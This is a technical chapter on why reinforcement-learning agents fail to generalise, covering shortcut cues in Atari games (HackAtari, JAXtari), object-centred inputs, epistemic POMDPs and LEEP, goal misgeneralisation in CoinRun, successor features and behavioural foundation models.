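This technique can change only what the game keeps in memory. In Kangaroo, HackAtari can remove the monkeys but can't move the ladders, because the ladders' fixed positions aren't stored in memory. Many of its variants therefore disable a game element, which happens to suit a study of simplification.

"Simpler" means simpler for someone who plays by the game's rules. The agent also never saw a road without traffic in training, so a drop in score alone isn't enough to identify which cue the agent was using. The cause is easier to identify in Pong.

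### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so in nearly every training frame the height of that paddle is a good estimate of the ball's height. An agent can therefore position its own paddle using either one. The opponent's paddle is also much larger than the ball, which may make it the easier cue to learn.

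Delfosse and colleagues found that agents had learned to follow the opponent's paddle. Freezing that paddle exposes this by breaking the link between its position and the ball's, just as switching on the brake light by hand would have exposed the confused driving policy in the previous section. The ball is still visible and moves as before, and the opponent misses more often, so a player who watches the ball should find the game easier.

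A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, and the agent's score is its own points minus the opponent's. The average scores were:

| Agent | Normal Pong | Opponent's paddle frozen |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| PPO, from pixels | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

A score of 19 corresponds to winning 21–2, and −15 to losing 21–6. DQN and PPO went from near-perfect play to heavy defeat against a weakened opponent. They had millions of frames to learn from their mistakes, but the opponent followed the ball in every frame, after both good and bad shots, so no mistake could have separated the two cues.

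The score of IMPALA, an algorithm in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their experience to one learner, fell by only three points. Agents can evidently learn the game without relying on the shortcut. The three agents differ in several ways, so this comparison can't show why IMPALA's score fell so little, and IMPALA was also weaker in the normal game. But someone choosing an agent by its score in the normal game would have picked DQN, which scored 21 points lower than IMPALA in the easier one.

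### Large drops from a high starting point

IMPALA was not robust in general. Its score fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games that Delfosse and colleagues tested, and yet its average over the altered games stayed above human level. The two results are compatible because of how the field averages Atari scores. The human-normalised score,

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{S_{\text{agent}} - S_{\text{random}}}{|S_{\text{human}} - S_{\text{random}}|},$$

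is 0 for random play and 1 for a reference human. RL agents score many times the human reference in some games. An agent that falls from 10 to 4 in one game and from 1.2 to 0.1 in another has lost more than half in both and now barely plays the second, but its average of about 2 is still twice the human level. A high average can therefore coexist with severe failures in individual games.

Delfosse and colleagues also had people play the games for comparison. Unlike the agents, the human players did not suffer large drops in performance on the simplified versions. According to the paper's appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions. The main text also mentions 134 participants, but 128 is the better figure to use because the appendix explains how it was reached.

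The comparison supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. People already know about balls and roads, while the agents had to learn about them from pixels and points. People can also change their approach during a game, for example by looking elsewhere after missing the ball twice while watching the wrong paddle. The agents' weights were fixed, and the four frames in an Atari agent's input cover only about a quarter of a second of play, so the agent has no record that its approach has just failed. Part of the human advantage may therefore come from adapting during play and not from having already learned the right cue. The drop in performance affects the agent's users equally under either explanation.

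### The same shortcuts in rebuilt games

Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote the games from scratch in *JAXtari* because of the limits of memory editing. Their versions run on graphics cards and have rules written in ordinary source code, so a researcher can move Kangaroo's ladders, change an object's appearance or alter an enemy's speed in a few lines. The team trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games and tested them on modified ones without further training. The agents mostly did worse on the modified games and rarely did better.

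Agents also found the same shortcuts in the rebuilt games as in the originals, for instance in Kangaroo and Bank Heist. The new code shares only the design of the game with the old program, so the regularities that agents exploit come from the games themselves, not from quirks of the 1970s hardware or its emulator.

Results from a system this flexible need more careful interpretation than results from simplified games. Some modifications, such as turning a bonus into a penalty, change what counts as success. An agent that keeps collecting the former bonus has not necessarily relied on a bad cue, because it received no signal that the rules had changed. A combined figure for all modifications would mix this kind of failure with failures of perception.

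A PPO agent can train from pixels for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics card, while the usual setup takes many hours. Researchers can therefore quickly check a suspected shortcut by retraining the agent in games where the cue no longer works.

### Lists of objects instead of pixels

These failures may occur because agents trained on pixels never form a concept of a ball or a paddle. *Object-centred* agents avoid the problem of perception because a separate program finds the objects and gives the policy a list of each one's type, position and velocity. The poster for the first HackAtari paper, by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, contrasted deep RL agents, which struggled with slight changes, with "adaptive neurosymbolic agents", which combine neural networks with explicit symbols or rules. The 2025 results were less favourable, because object-centred agents still failed on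 simplified games, although they lost less performance than pixel-based ones.

The Pong example would lead one to expect this. A list of objects gives the exact heights of both the ball and the opponent's paddle, but the two still rise and fall together throughout training, and the list doesn't indicate which of them matters.

Object lists can also introduce a weakness of their own. They usually give positions in fixed screen coordinates, so "the cauldron is five pixels to my right" is a different input at every place on the screen, and the agent has to learn the same response many times over. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, instead measured every position from an *anchor*, usually the player's own figure. If $p_i$ is the position of object $i$ and $p_\psi$ that of the anchor, the agent receives $p_i - p_\psi$. When the whole scene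 shifts by $b$, the shift cancels:

$$(p_i + b) - (p_\psi + b) = p_i - p_\psi.$$

The policy's input is unchanged, so its behaviour stays the same whatever it has learned. Similarly, the offset between camera and robot dropped out of the movement equation in the section on cameras.

Derstroff and colleagues trained five kinds of agent on 13 Atari games. One used PPO on pixels, and the other four took lists of objects in screen or relative coordinates and processed them with either a simple feed-forward network or a transformer, the architecture behind language models. One test shifted the picture on the screen, and another used a selection of HackAtari variants. Each test was available for ten of the games. Losses are given as percentages of the agent's performance in the original games.

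| Agent | Score in original games (human = 1) | Loss, picture shifted | Loss, HackAtari variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on pixels | 0.69 | 88 | 7 |
| Feed-forward, screen coordinates | 0.62 | 44 | 62 |
| Feed-forward, relative coordinates | 0.77 | 5 | 7 |
| Transformer, screen coordinates | 0.54 | 50 | 30 |
| Transformer, relative coordinates | 1.10 | 1 | 4 |

Relative coordinates help with both architectures and on every measure. Shifting the picture is an especially clean test because it only moves the game into previously empty border and cuts nothing off. The pixel agent lost 88% of its performance, consistent with Korkmaz's finding that an agent can fail after a shift of a single pixel.

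Derstroff and colleagues also listed the same objects in a different order. The feed-forward agents lost 85% to 93% of their performance with either kind of coordinates, because such a network learns what each slot in the list usually contains. The transformers, which treat the list as an unordered set, lost almost nothing. Robustness to position and to order each came from building the corresponding symmetry into the input or the network.

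The 7% loss of the pixel agent on HackAtari seems to contradict the results from 2025. Much of the difference probably lies in which variants each team chose and how it averaged them. Derstroff and colleagues define retained performance as

$$\varrho = \frac{r_{\text{var}} - r_{\min}}{r_{\text{org}} - r_{\min}},$$

where $r_{\text{org}}$ and $r_{\text{var}}$ are the scores in the original game and the variant, and $r_{\min}$ is the lowest possible score. By this measure, the PPO agent that fell from 18 to −15 in Pong would retain $(−15+21)/(18+21)$, or 15%. But the figures in the table are interquartile means, which leave out the lowest and the highest quarter of the results. A complete collapse in one or two of ten games could disappear from such an average. It describes the typical variant well and says little about the worst ones, and shortcuts tend to show up in the worst ones.

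A Pong policy that uses relative coordinates could still follow the wrong paddle. Measuring positions from the agent's own paddle removes any dependence on where the scene lies on the screen, but the policy still receives the opponent's relative height. When only the opponent freezes, the relations between the objects change, so the cancellation described above does not protect the policy.

The choice of anchor also matters. In Tag, a simple game in which the agent must catch a moving target among distractors, the transformer made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as the anchor and 20.7 with the target. It made only 1.4 when the team measured positions from a fixed landmark and 0.7 from one of the distractors, compared with 1.8 in ordinary coordinates. Measuring from a landmark also cancels any shift of the whole scene, so that property alone did not produce the gain. The agent benefited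 from coordinates that simplified the decision, such as the direction from the player to the target. With the player as the anchor, it also coped with ten distractors after training with five.

Derstroff and colleagues picked each anchor by hand and read the exact positions of the Atari objects from the game's memory. A robot would have to estimate these positions from camera images. All the HackAtari-based results come from overlapping teams at the Technical University of Darmstadt, so tests by an outside group would be valuable.

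### A visible task that is partly hidden

The Pong example shows that an agent may learn the wrong rule. Ghosh and colleagues examined a different problem, which arises even if the training and test levels come from the same source and the agent's rule is the best one for every training level. They illustrated it with a robotic zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited.

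The robot can look for the otters through the enclosure windows one after another, which finds them 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map at the entrance, which always marks the right enclosure. After enough practice in the training zoos, the robot reads their maps perfectly and finds the otters 100% of the time that way, so ordinary RL trains it to use the map instead of checking the windows.

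In a new zoo, the robot reads maps less reliably because it has learned from a limited number of them. Suppose it picks the right enclosure 80% of the time. Peeking would now be better by 15 points, but the robot has learned to avoid it because it was the worse choice in every training zoo. Training in enough zoos would solve the problem by improving the robot's map-reading. With a limited number, the robot would do better with a strategy that tolerates its own errors.

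The map contains all the information the task requires, so in the usual sense nothing is hidden from the robot. But the robot can't interpret every new map correctly, so the otters' location is effectively uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues treat this uncertainty as if it were a hidden part of the world.

The standard model for hidden information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It extends the Markov decision process of the previous sections by letting the agent observe only part of the state. In the version of Ghosh and colleagues, the *epistemic POMDP*, the hidden part is the question of which possible world the agent is in. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be everything that training reveals about the environment. Many environments $\mathcal{M}$ fit this evidence equally well on the training levels but differ elsewhere. Given a prior belief about environments, Bayes' rule yields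 a probability $P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})$ for each. An episode then runs as follows:

1. Chance draws an environment $\mathcal{M}$ from $P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})$.
2. The full state is the pair $(\mathcal{M}, s_t)$, but the agent observes only $s_t$.
3. The agent acts, and rewards and new states follow the rules of $\mathcal{M}$, which stays the same until the episode ends.

Each $\mathcal{M}$ is a hypothesis about all levels rather than a single one. For the zookeeper, a blue wavy line on a map might stand for an otter pool under one hypothesis and a river under another, and both hypotheses could fit every training map.

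The value of a policy in the epistemic POMDP is its average reward over the hypotheses,

$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\big].$$

If the true environment is drawn from the prior, $J_{\text{po}}$ equals the agent's expected reward at test time, so a designer who wants good performance on new levels should maximise it. Standard RL instead maximises reward on the training levels as if they were the whole environment, which amounts to assuming that a single hypothesis about the environment is true.

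### Guessing the same label twice

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on a task that is almost ordinary image classification. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name which of ten types it is. It loses one point for each wrong guess and then guesses again from the same picture. The episode ends when it guesses correctly or has made 20 guesses. The researchers trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones.

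On each new picture, the agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer until time ran out, because its policy mapped each picture to one answer and the picture did not change between guesses. This behaviour did not reduce the agent's reward during training, because it had learned the right answer for every training picture and never needed a second guess.

The team compared the DQN agent with two alternatives that behave identically to it on the training pictures. One makes the same first guess as the DQN agent and then picks labels at random. The other tries labels in order, from most to least likely. Both did better than the DQN agent on new pictures.

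A small calculation shows how much the repetition can cost. Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time and the agent may make at most ten guesses. If it keeps repeating a wrong first guess, it pays 10 points in 20% of cases:

$$0.8\times 0 + 0.2\times 10 = 2.$$

If the agent instead switches to a second guess that is always right, it is penalised for only one wrong guess when its first guess fails, so the average penalty is $0.2\times 1 = 0.2$. Even choosing at random among all ten labels after the first mistake lowers the average to about 1.3. With the experiment's limit of 20 guesses, the average penalty would be 4 points for repeating the first guess and still 0.2 for switching to a correct second guess.

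All three strategies make the same first guess, so they have the same classification accuracy and would perform equally well in ordinary supervised learning, where each picture allows one attempt. Their performance differs here only because the task continues after a mistake. A robot arm that closes on empty air, detects that the bowl is still in the same place and repeats the same movement is behaving much like the DQN agent.

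The best policy for this task has a memory, since it must know which labels it has already tried. An agent without memory can only spread its guesses. Say it chooses label $y$ with probability $q_y$ at every attempt, and $p_y$ is the probability that $y$ is right. With no limit on the number of guesses, it makes on average $1/q_y - 1$ mistakes before it hits $y$, so its expected cost is

$$\sum_y p_y\Big(\frac{1}{q_y}-1\Big).$$

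The agent loses the fewest points on average when $q_y$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_y}$. If the two remaining labels have probabilities of 80% and 20%, the agent should choose the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, which loses 0.8 points on average. Always choosing the likelier label would be best if the agent had only one attempt, but here its expected loss is infinite, because in 20% of cases the agent would keep choosing the wrong label forever.

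### Why a policy that is usually optimal can do badly

The clothing task has a mild penalty for each error. When the penalty is large, acting on the most likely hypothesis can be much worse. Suppose that after training there is a 99% probability that pressing a switch earns 1 point and a 1% probability that it loses 199. Always pressing is optimal with 99% probability, yet its average result is $0.99 - 1.99 = -1$ point per step. Pressing at random half the time loses 0.5 points per step on average, and never pressing loses nothing. Ghosh and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that a policy can be optimal with probability arbitrarily close to 1 and still do worse than random behaviour.

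The best choice may be one that is optimal in none of the possible environments. For example, an agent may face two switches, one that earns 1 point and one that loses 2 points, with equal chances of either being the good one. Pressing either switch then loses half a point on average. An agent without memory should leave both alone, though a fully informed agent would press the good one in either environment. The zookeeper's peeking is a choice of this kind, since a robot that could read every map would have no need to look through the windows. For the same reason, a designer can't in general find a good policy by training a separate expert for each hypothesis and picking among their actions.

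Many RL algorithms make an agent act somewhat randomly during training, and one might hope that this would serve as the necessary hedge. Ghosh and colleagues show that it can fail when the randomness ignores what the agent is uncertain about. In their example, the agent makes a series of left-or-right choices, and the reward lies either at the far left or at the far right, with equal probability. A sensible agent without memory picks a side at random with its first choice and then keeps to it, which leads to the reward in half of its attempts. Suppose the agent also turns the wrong way 10% of the time at each later choice. In a series of 50 choices, its success rate falls to

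$$0.5\times 0.9^{49} \approx 0.3\%.$$

A deterministic agent goes to the same end every time, so it never succeeds in half of the possible environments. A useful method has to add randomness only where the agent is unsure.

### LEEP

Calculating the full range of environments that fit the evidence is impractical for a game played from images. LEEP, short for Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP, is Ghosh and colleagues' approximation. It trains several policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and discourages them from disagreeing:

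1. The algorithm draws levels from the training set at random, with replacement, to make a separate sample for each of four policies.
2. Each policy plays levels from its own sample.
3. PPO updates each policy to earn more reward, with a penalty for deviating from a combined policy.
4. After many rounds of steps 2 and 3, the combined policy plays the test levels.

If each sample is drawn with replacement and has as many draws as there are training levels, it misses about 37% of the levels. Each policy's sample represents one hypothesis about what the game is like, and the differences between the policies indicate what the training levels leave uncertain.

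The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, then rescales these values so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\max_i \pi_i(a'\mid s)}.$$

The loss for policy $i$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_i) = \mathcal{L}^{\text{RL}}(\pi_i) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

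where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Taking the highest probability that any policy gives an action keeps that action likely even when only one policy favours it. Suppose three policies go left at a junction with 98% probability and the fourth goes right with 98%. An average of the four would go right 26% of the time, while the combined policy goes right half the time. If the agent returns to the junction after a dead end, it has a fair chance of trying the other way. Where all four policies agree, the combined policy is no more random than they are, so LEEP adds randomness mainly where the policies' experience differs. The penalty also discourages a policy from learning a trick that suits only one level, because policies that have not trained on that level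 are unlikely to have learned it.

Ghosh and colleagues trained LEEP and PPO on 200 levels of each of the four Procgen games, with five runs per game. LEEP earned clearly more reward than PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish with less variation between runs. The gap between training and test reward was smaller for LEEP in all four games. When trained on only 50 levels of Maze, LEEP avoided the decline that had taken PPO below random play. Both methods had the same total amount of play, which LEEP divided among its four policies, so its gains do not come from extra experience. However, LEEP needed a graphics card for each policy.

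The team also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Four policies trained without the penalty generalised better than PPO in Maze but not as well as LEEP. Replacing the maximum with an average lowered performance on new levels. Distral, an older method with a similar structure that was designed for learning several tasks at once, learned the training levels faster than LEEP but did not generalise as well. These comparisons suggest that the way LEEP combines the policies accounts for part of the improvement.

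Four policies only roughly approximate the range of environments that fit the evidence, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, and they tested games with a known generalisation gap. More fundamentally, resampling the training levels can reveal only uncertainty that shows up in the differences between them. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball in every game, so four agents trained on different samples of those games could all learn to follow the paddle. Their policies would then match, and the penalty for disagreement would be zero. The combined agent would follow the paddle too, with no randomness to help it when the paddle froze.

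## When the reward or goal changes after training

In Pong with a frozen paddle, the scoring is the same as in training. If the designer changes the reward itself, a policy trained for one task keeps its old behaviour, as in the upside-down bowl example, because the reward isn't one of its inputs.

### New goals for an old game

Lake and colleagues illustrated this with the Atari game Frostbite in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). The player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out, and can collect fish for extra points. Someone who knows the game could adopt any of these goals at once:

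- get the lowest possible score;
- come as close as possible to 300 points without exceeding it;
- beat a friend, but only just, to spare them embarrassment;
- finish each level at the last possible moment;
- reach the furthest unexplored level, whatever the score.

Lake and colleagues expected that changing a DQN agent's goal would be devastating unless the agent was retrained. They didn't test this, but their prediction follows from the agent learning only one total of future reward for each action. If a fish and an ice floe are worth one point each, a total of 6 could come from one fish and five floes or from five fish and one floe. If fish stop earning points, the designer can't tell from the total whether to subtract 1 or 5.

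Some of the goals also require information the agent lacks. The friend's score isn't on the agent's screen, and an agent that receives only the last four frames has no record of the levels it reached in earlier games. In these cases, adding an input for the reward would not be enough.

People come to Frostbite with years of experience of other tasks, while the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agree that this makes the comparison unfair, and argue that machines should therefore face the kind of learning problem that people do. They also grant that one network can learn several tasks if an input indicates which one applies, but adding a task takes substantial further training.

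The obvious remedy is to retrain the policy on the new reward. In the first HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues used a language model to write a new reward for the game Seaquest that encouraged rescuing divers as well as shooting enemies, then trained agents on it. This works when the designer has a simulator and enough time, but people don't need to retrain this way when a friend suggests a new way to play.

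### Keeping the skill but pursuing the wrong goal

A policy can also pursue the wrong goal when the reward stays the same. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still ran and jumped competently to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

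Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. In a *capability failure*, the skill itself breaks down, and the agent dies or gets stuck. Both lower the reward, but a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage because it can reliably reach states that nobody wanted. A robot that carefully carries a plate to where the rack used to be and lets go has misgeneralised its goal, whereas dropping the plate on the way would be a capability failure.

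A success rate alone can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end still collected a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, so the trained agent mostly picked up coins that happened to lie in its path. Its small advantage may only come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

To separate the two failures formally, Langosco and colleagues use an agent's path to calculate the probability that it was pursuing some reward rather than following a fixed rule from situations to actions. In a small grid world, this probability was over 99.9% for a policy that headed for the goal's old location, and about 7% for one that had memorised a single route and got stuck from a new starting point. The calculation requires a list of plausible rewards with a prior probability for each, and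 quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

Even when an agent clearly has a goal, identifying it takes further experiments. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the end wall" both fit the behaviour. Each agent had an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor walked through it in all 114 cases. The actor had learned to go right, so a designer who inspected the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

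Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents go for it much more often, and more variation increased this further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. But a little variation isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

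An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to the reward in training. In another maze, agents earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

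### Old goals after retraining

Retraining on a new goal doesn't necessarily erase the old one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. Twelve learned a single goal, and the rest learned one goal and then a second. The researchers then had each agent choose between the objects in all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with shapes or a colour that no agent had seen.

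The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score per object, fitted to some of an agent's choices, correctly predicted which object it would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. After the second stage, agents still placed some value on features of the first goal, even when the second goal did not share them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued the second goal's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. For instance, an agent trained on a red ring and then on a red cross can go on relying on redness and learn little about crosses. The order of training therefore affects what an agent values, and a designer who tests only the latest goal can miss preferences left over from an earlier one.

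It is hard to predict from general principles which feature an agent will prefer. Brown and Young found that shape usually guided their agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in an agent they had trained to find a yellow line. When they offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

### Giving the policy its goal as an input

If the goal will vary, the designer can make it an input. A *goal-conditioned* policy $\pi(a\mid s,g)$ receives the state $s$ and a goal $g$, such as the coordinates where a block should end up. A goal-conditioned value function $Q(s,a,g)$ estimates future reward for that goal. During training, the goal changes from one attempt to the next, so a network that ignores it can't earn much reward. In a VLA, the written instruction serves as the goal.

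A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input, so the user can switch goals without retraining, but the network still has to learn from examples how each goal should change its actions. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained agents on goals from one quadrant of a workspace and tested them on goals from all four. It compared an ordinary agent with one that had a built-in rotation symmetry, so that rotating the scene rotates the action with it. Both performed worse than when trained on goals from the whole workspace, although the symmetric agent did better than the ordinary one.

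*Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) tries to extend imitation learning beyond the demonstrated goals. It treats a new goal as a demonstrated one plus an offset, and learns from pairs of demonstrations how such offsets change the action. If the demonstrations place a block 0 to 30 centimetres from the robot and the new target is at 40, the policy can start from the demonstration at 25 and add an offset of 15, a difference that occurs between pairs of demonstrations. The method substantially raised success on unseen goals in five simulated and two real tasks. It requires compact goals such as coordinates, and does not yet work with goals given as images or sentences.

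A target position is also a narrow kind of goal. It can specify where a block should go, but not "collect as many fish as possible" or "move quickly without raising the arms", which depend on the whole attempt. Those goals require a way to give the policy a reward.

### Successor features

The single number that DQN learns mixes what will happen with how much it is worth. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the two apart. They describe each step by a list of features $\phi$, such as whether the agent caught a fish, and write the reward as a weighted sum, $r = \phi^\top w$. The weights $w$ don't change during an attempt, so they factor out of the expected future reward:

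$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k \phi_{t+k+1}^\top w\Big] = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives later steps less weight. The vector $\psi^\pi$ contains the *successor features*, the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows policy $\pi$. A new reward changes $w$ but not $\psi^\pi$.

Suppose the two features in Frostbite are fish caught and floes touched, and the agent has learned their totals for two possible jumps. The agent learned the first policy with weights $(1,1)$, so fish and floes counted equally, and the second with weights $(1,0)$, so only fish counted.

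| Policy followed after the jump | Jump left (fish, floes) | Jump right (fish, floes) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for fish and floes | (2, 3) | (1, 5) |
| Trained for fish only | (4, 0) | (3, 0) |

With the first policy alone and its original weights, jumping left is worth $2+3=5$ and jumping right is worth $1+5=6$, so the agent goes right. If the designer changes the weights to $(1,0)$, left is worth 2 and right is worth 1, so the agent goes left. It switches to the better action for fish without playing another game or changing the network's parameters.

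The 2 is only what the agent would catch if it then returned to its old habits, however. A policy trained for fish would catch 4. Barreto and colleagues therefore store several policies and choose the action with the highest value under any of them:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w.$$

If the successor features are exact, this combined policy provably does at least as well on the new reward as every stored policy, but it can still be far from the best possible. For the lowest-score goal, the weights become $(-1,-1)$ and the four entries in the table are worth −5, −6, −4 and −3, so the agent jumps right. Standing still would be worth 0, but neither stored policy learned to do that.

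A second theorem limits the loss by the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights $w_j$ for which the agent has an optimal policy. With exact successor features, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert,$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of the feature vector. Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and suppose the agent gains at most one fish or one floe per step, so $\phi_{\max}=1$. Lowering the value of a floe from 1 to 0.9 can then cost at most 2 points, out of a possible total of 10. For the lowest-score goal, the bound is about 45, which guarantees nothing.

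The method also depends on its features to express the new reward. If no feature records the time left in a level, no choice of weights can reward finishing at the last moment. A target of exactly 300 points isn't a weighted sum of fish and floes either, because collecting another fish helps at 250 points but overshoots the target at 300. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to rewards that the features can't express exactly, but the features still lack the missing information. If the floes begin to move differently, the stored totals are wrong whatever the weights.

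Within these limits, Barreto and colleagues' method worked well. In a simulated building with three classes of objects, they changed the value of each class every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in all. Their agent earned more than twice the average reward of an earlier method for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In another test, a simulated arm trained on four target positions also improved at reaching eight others. But its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had specified in advance which goals might matter.

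### Behavioural foundation models

Recent work tries to learn the features and a policy for every set of weights in advance, before anyone has specified a task. The result is a *behavioural foundation model*. It accepts a new reward in four steps:

1. During training, the model learns features $\phi(s)$ and a policy $\pi_z$ that takes a task vector $z$ as an input. Training rewards the policy with $\phi(s)^\top z$ for many different values of $z$.
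2. The designer writes a new reward $r$ and computes it for a sample of stored states.
3. Linear regression finds the task vector whose reward comes closest to the new one, $\hat z = \arg\min_z \mathbb{E}_s\big[(\phi(s)^\top z - r(s))^2\big]$.
4. The policy runs with $\hat z$ as its input and its weights unchanged.

The policy therefore receives the reward as an input, in compressed form. *TD-JEPA* (2025) explains that, for one such model, the policies are in theory optimal for every reward that is a weighted sum of the learned features. For other rewards, the regression gives only the closest approximation.

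*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) trained a model of this type on a simulated human body, using about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings to keep its movements natural. The paper then tested the model on 45 rewards for behaviours such as jumping or moving forward. On average, it earned 61% as much reward as TD3, a standard RL algorithm retrained from scratch for each task. A larger version with 288 million parameters reached 72%. The original model took about 12 seconds to compute the new reward, find the task vector and run a 300-step episode.

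The 61% may understate how useful the behaviour was. Fifty people who compared video clips judged that the model and TD3 carried out the reward tasks about equally often, and found the model's movements more human-like in 83% of cases. The model did worse on tasks very different from the recordings, such as movements on the ground. It also receives only the state of its own body, so it can't navigate a room or handle objects.

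*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to a physical humanoid, the Unitree G1. One policy, trained in simulation, followed new rewards for walking speed, wrist height and crouching without retraining. Adding two rewards together made the robot walk backward with its arms raised. These hardware results are demonstrations without success rates. In simulation, the team compared the deployable policy, which had to cope with varied physics and limited sensors, with an idealised one that received the full state in fixed physics. The deployable policy did 2.5% worse at tracking motions, 10.7% worse at reaching poses and 25.9% worse on rewards, making rewards the least reliable way to specify a task. For one reward, performance varied widely with the random sample of states used to find the task vector, and a few samples gave very poor behaviour.

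In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to the regression. If one state in 100 has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, an estimate of zero everywhere has a mean squared error of only 0.01 but gives no information about the goal. Their method, BLS, starts with the task vector from the regression and adjusts it so that high-reward states score above low-reward ones. The adjustment takes about a second and doesn't change the policy's weights.

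They tested it on nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks from the OGBench benchmark. The table gives success rates in per cent for TD-JEPA, which had the highest averages with BLS.

| Task | Exact state: regression | Exact state: BLS | Images: regression | Images: BLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk through a medium-sized maze | 63.1 | 83.2 | 75.5 | 88.8 |
| Move one cube | 20.3 | 55.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
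| Move two cubes | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Button puzzle | 11.2 | 14.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Average of all nine tasks | 32.6 | 45.3 | 35.7 | 39.8 |

Better inference helps considerably, but the model still almost never moves two cubes to their targets. Learning more features isn't a reliable fix either. When another model, HILP, used 500 features instead of 50, its success rate in the medium maze fell from 74.3% to 9.2% with plain regression, though it still reached 79.6% with BLS.

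Tu and colleagues also compared HILP with a goal-conditioned policy built on the same learned representation. The goal-conditioned policy received each goal directly and succeeded in 37.7% of trials, compared with 31.1% for HILP with regression and 39.1% for HILP with BLS. With BLS, having to infer the task from a reward no longer put HILP at a disadvantage on average. But the goal-conditioned policy failed in more than 60% of trials even though it was given the goal, so it has a problem with skill that a better task vector can't solve.

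### Planning for a new reward

An agent can also learn a model of how the world responds to its actions, then choose its actions once it knows the reward. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) lists such world models, combined with planning, as one of the main approaches to zero-shot RL. The planner proposes many sequences of actions, uses the model to predict where each would lead, rates the predicted states with the new reward and starts carrying out the best sequence. The reward can be any function of the model's predictions, not just a weighted sum of features. For Frostbite, a planner could use "close to 300 without going over" directly as the reward, provided the model predicted the game score.

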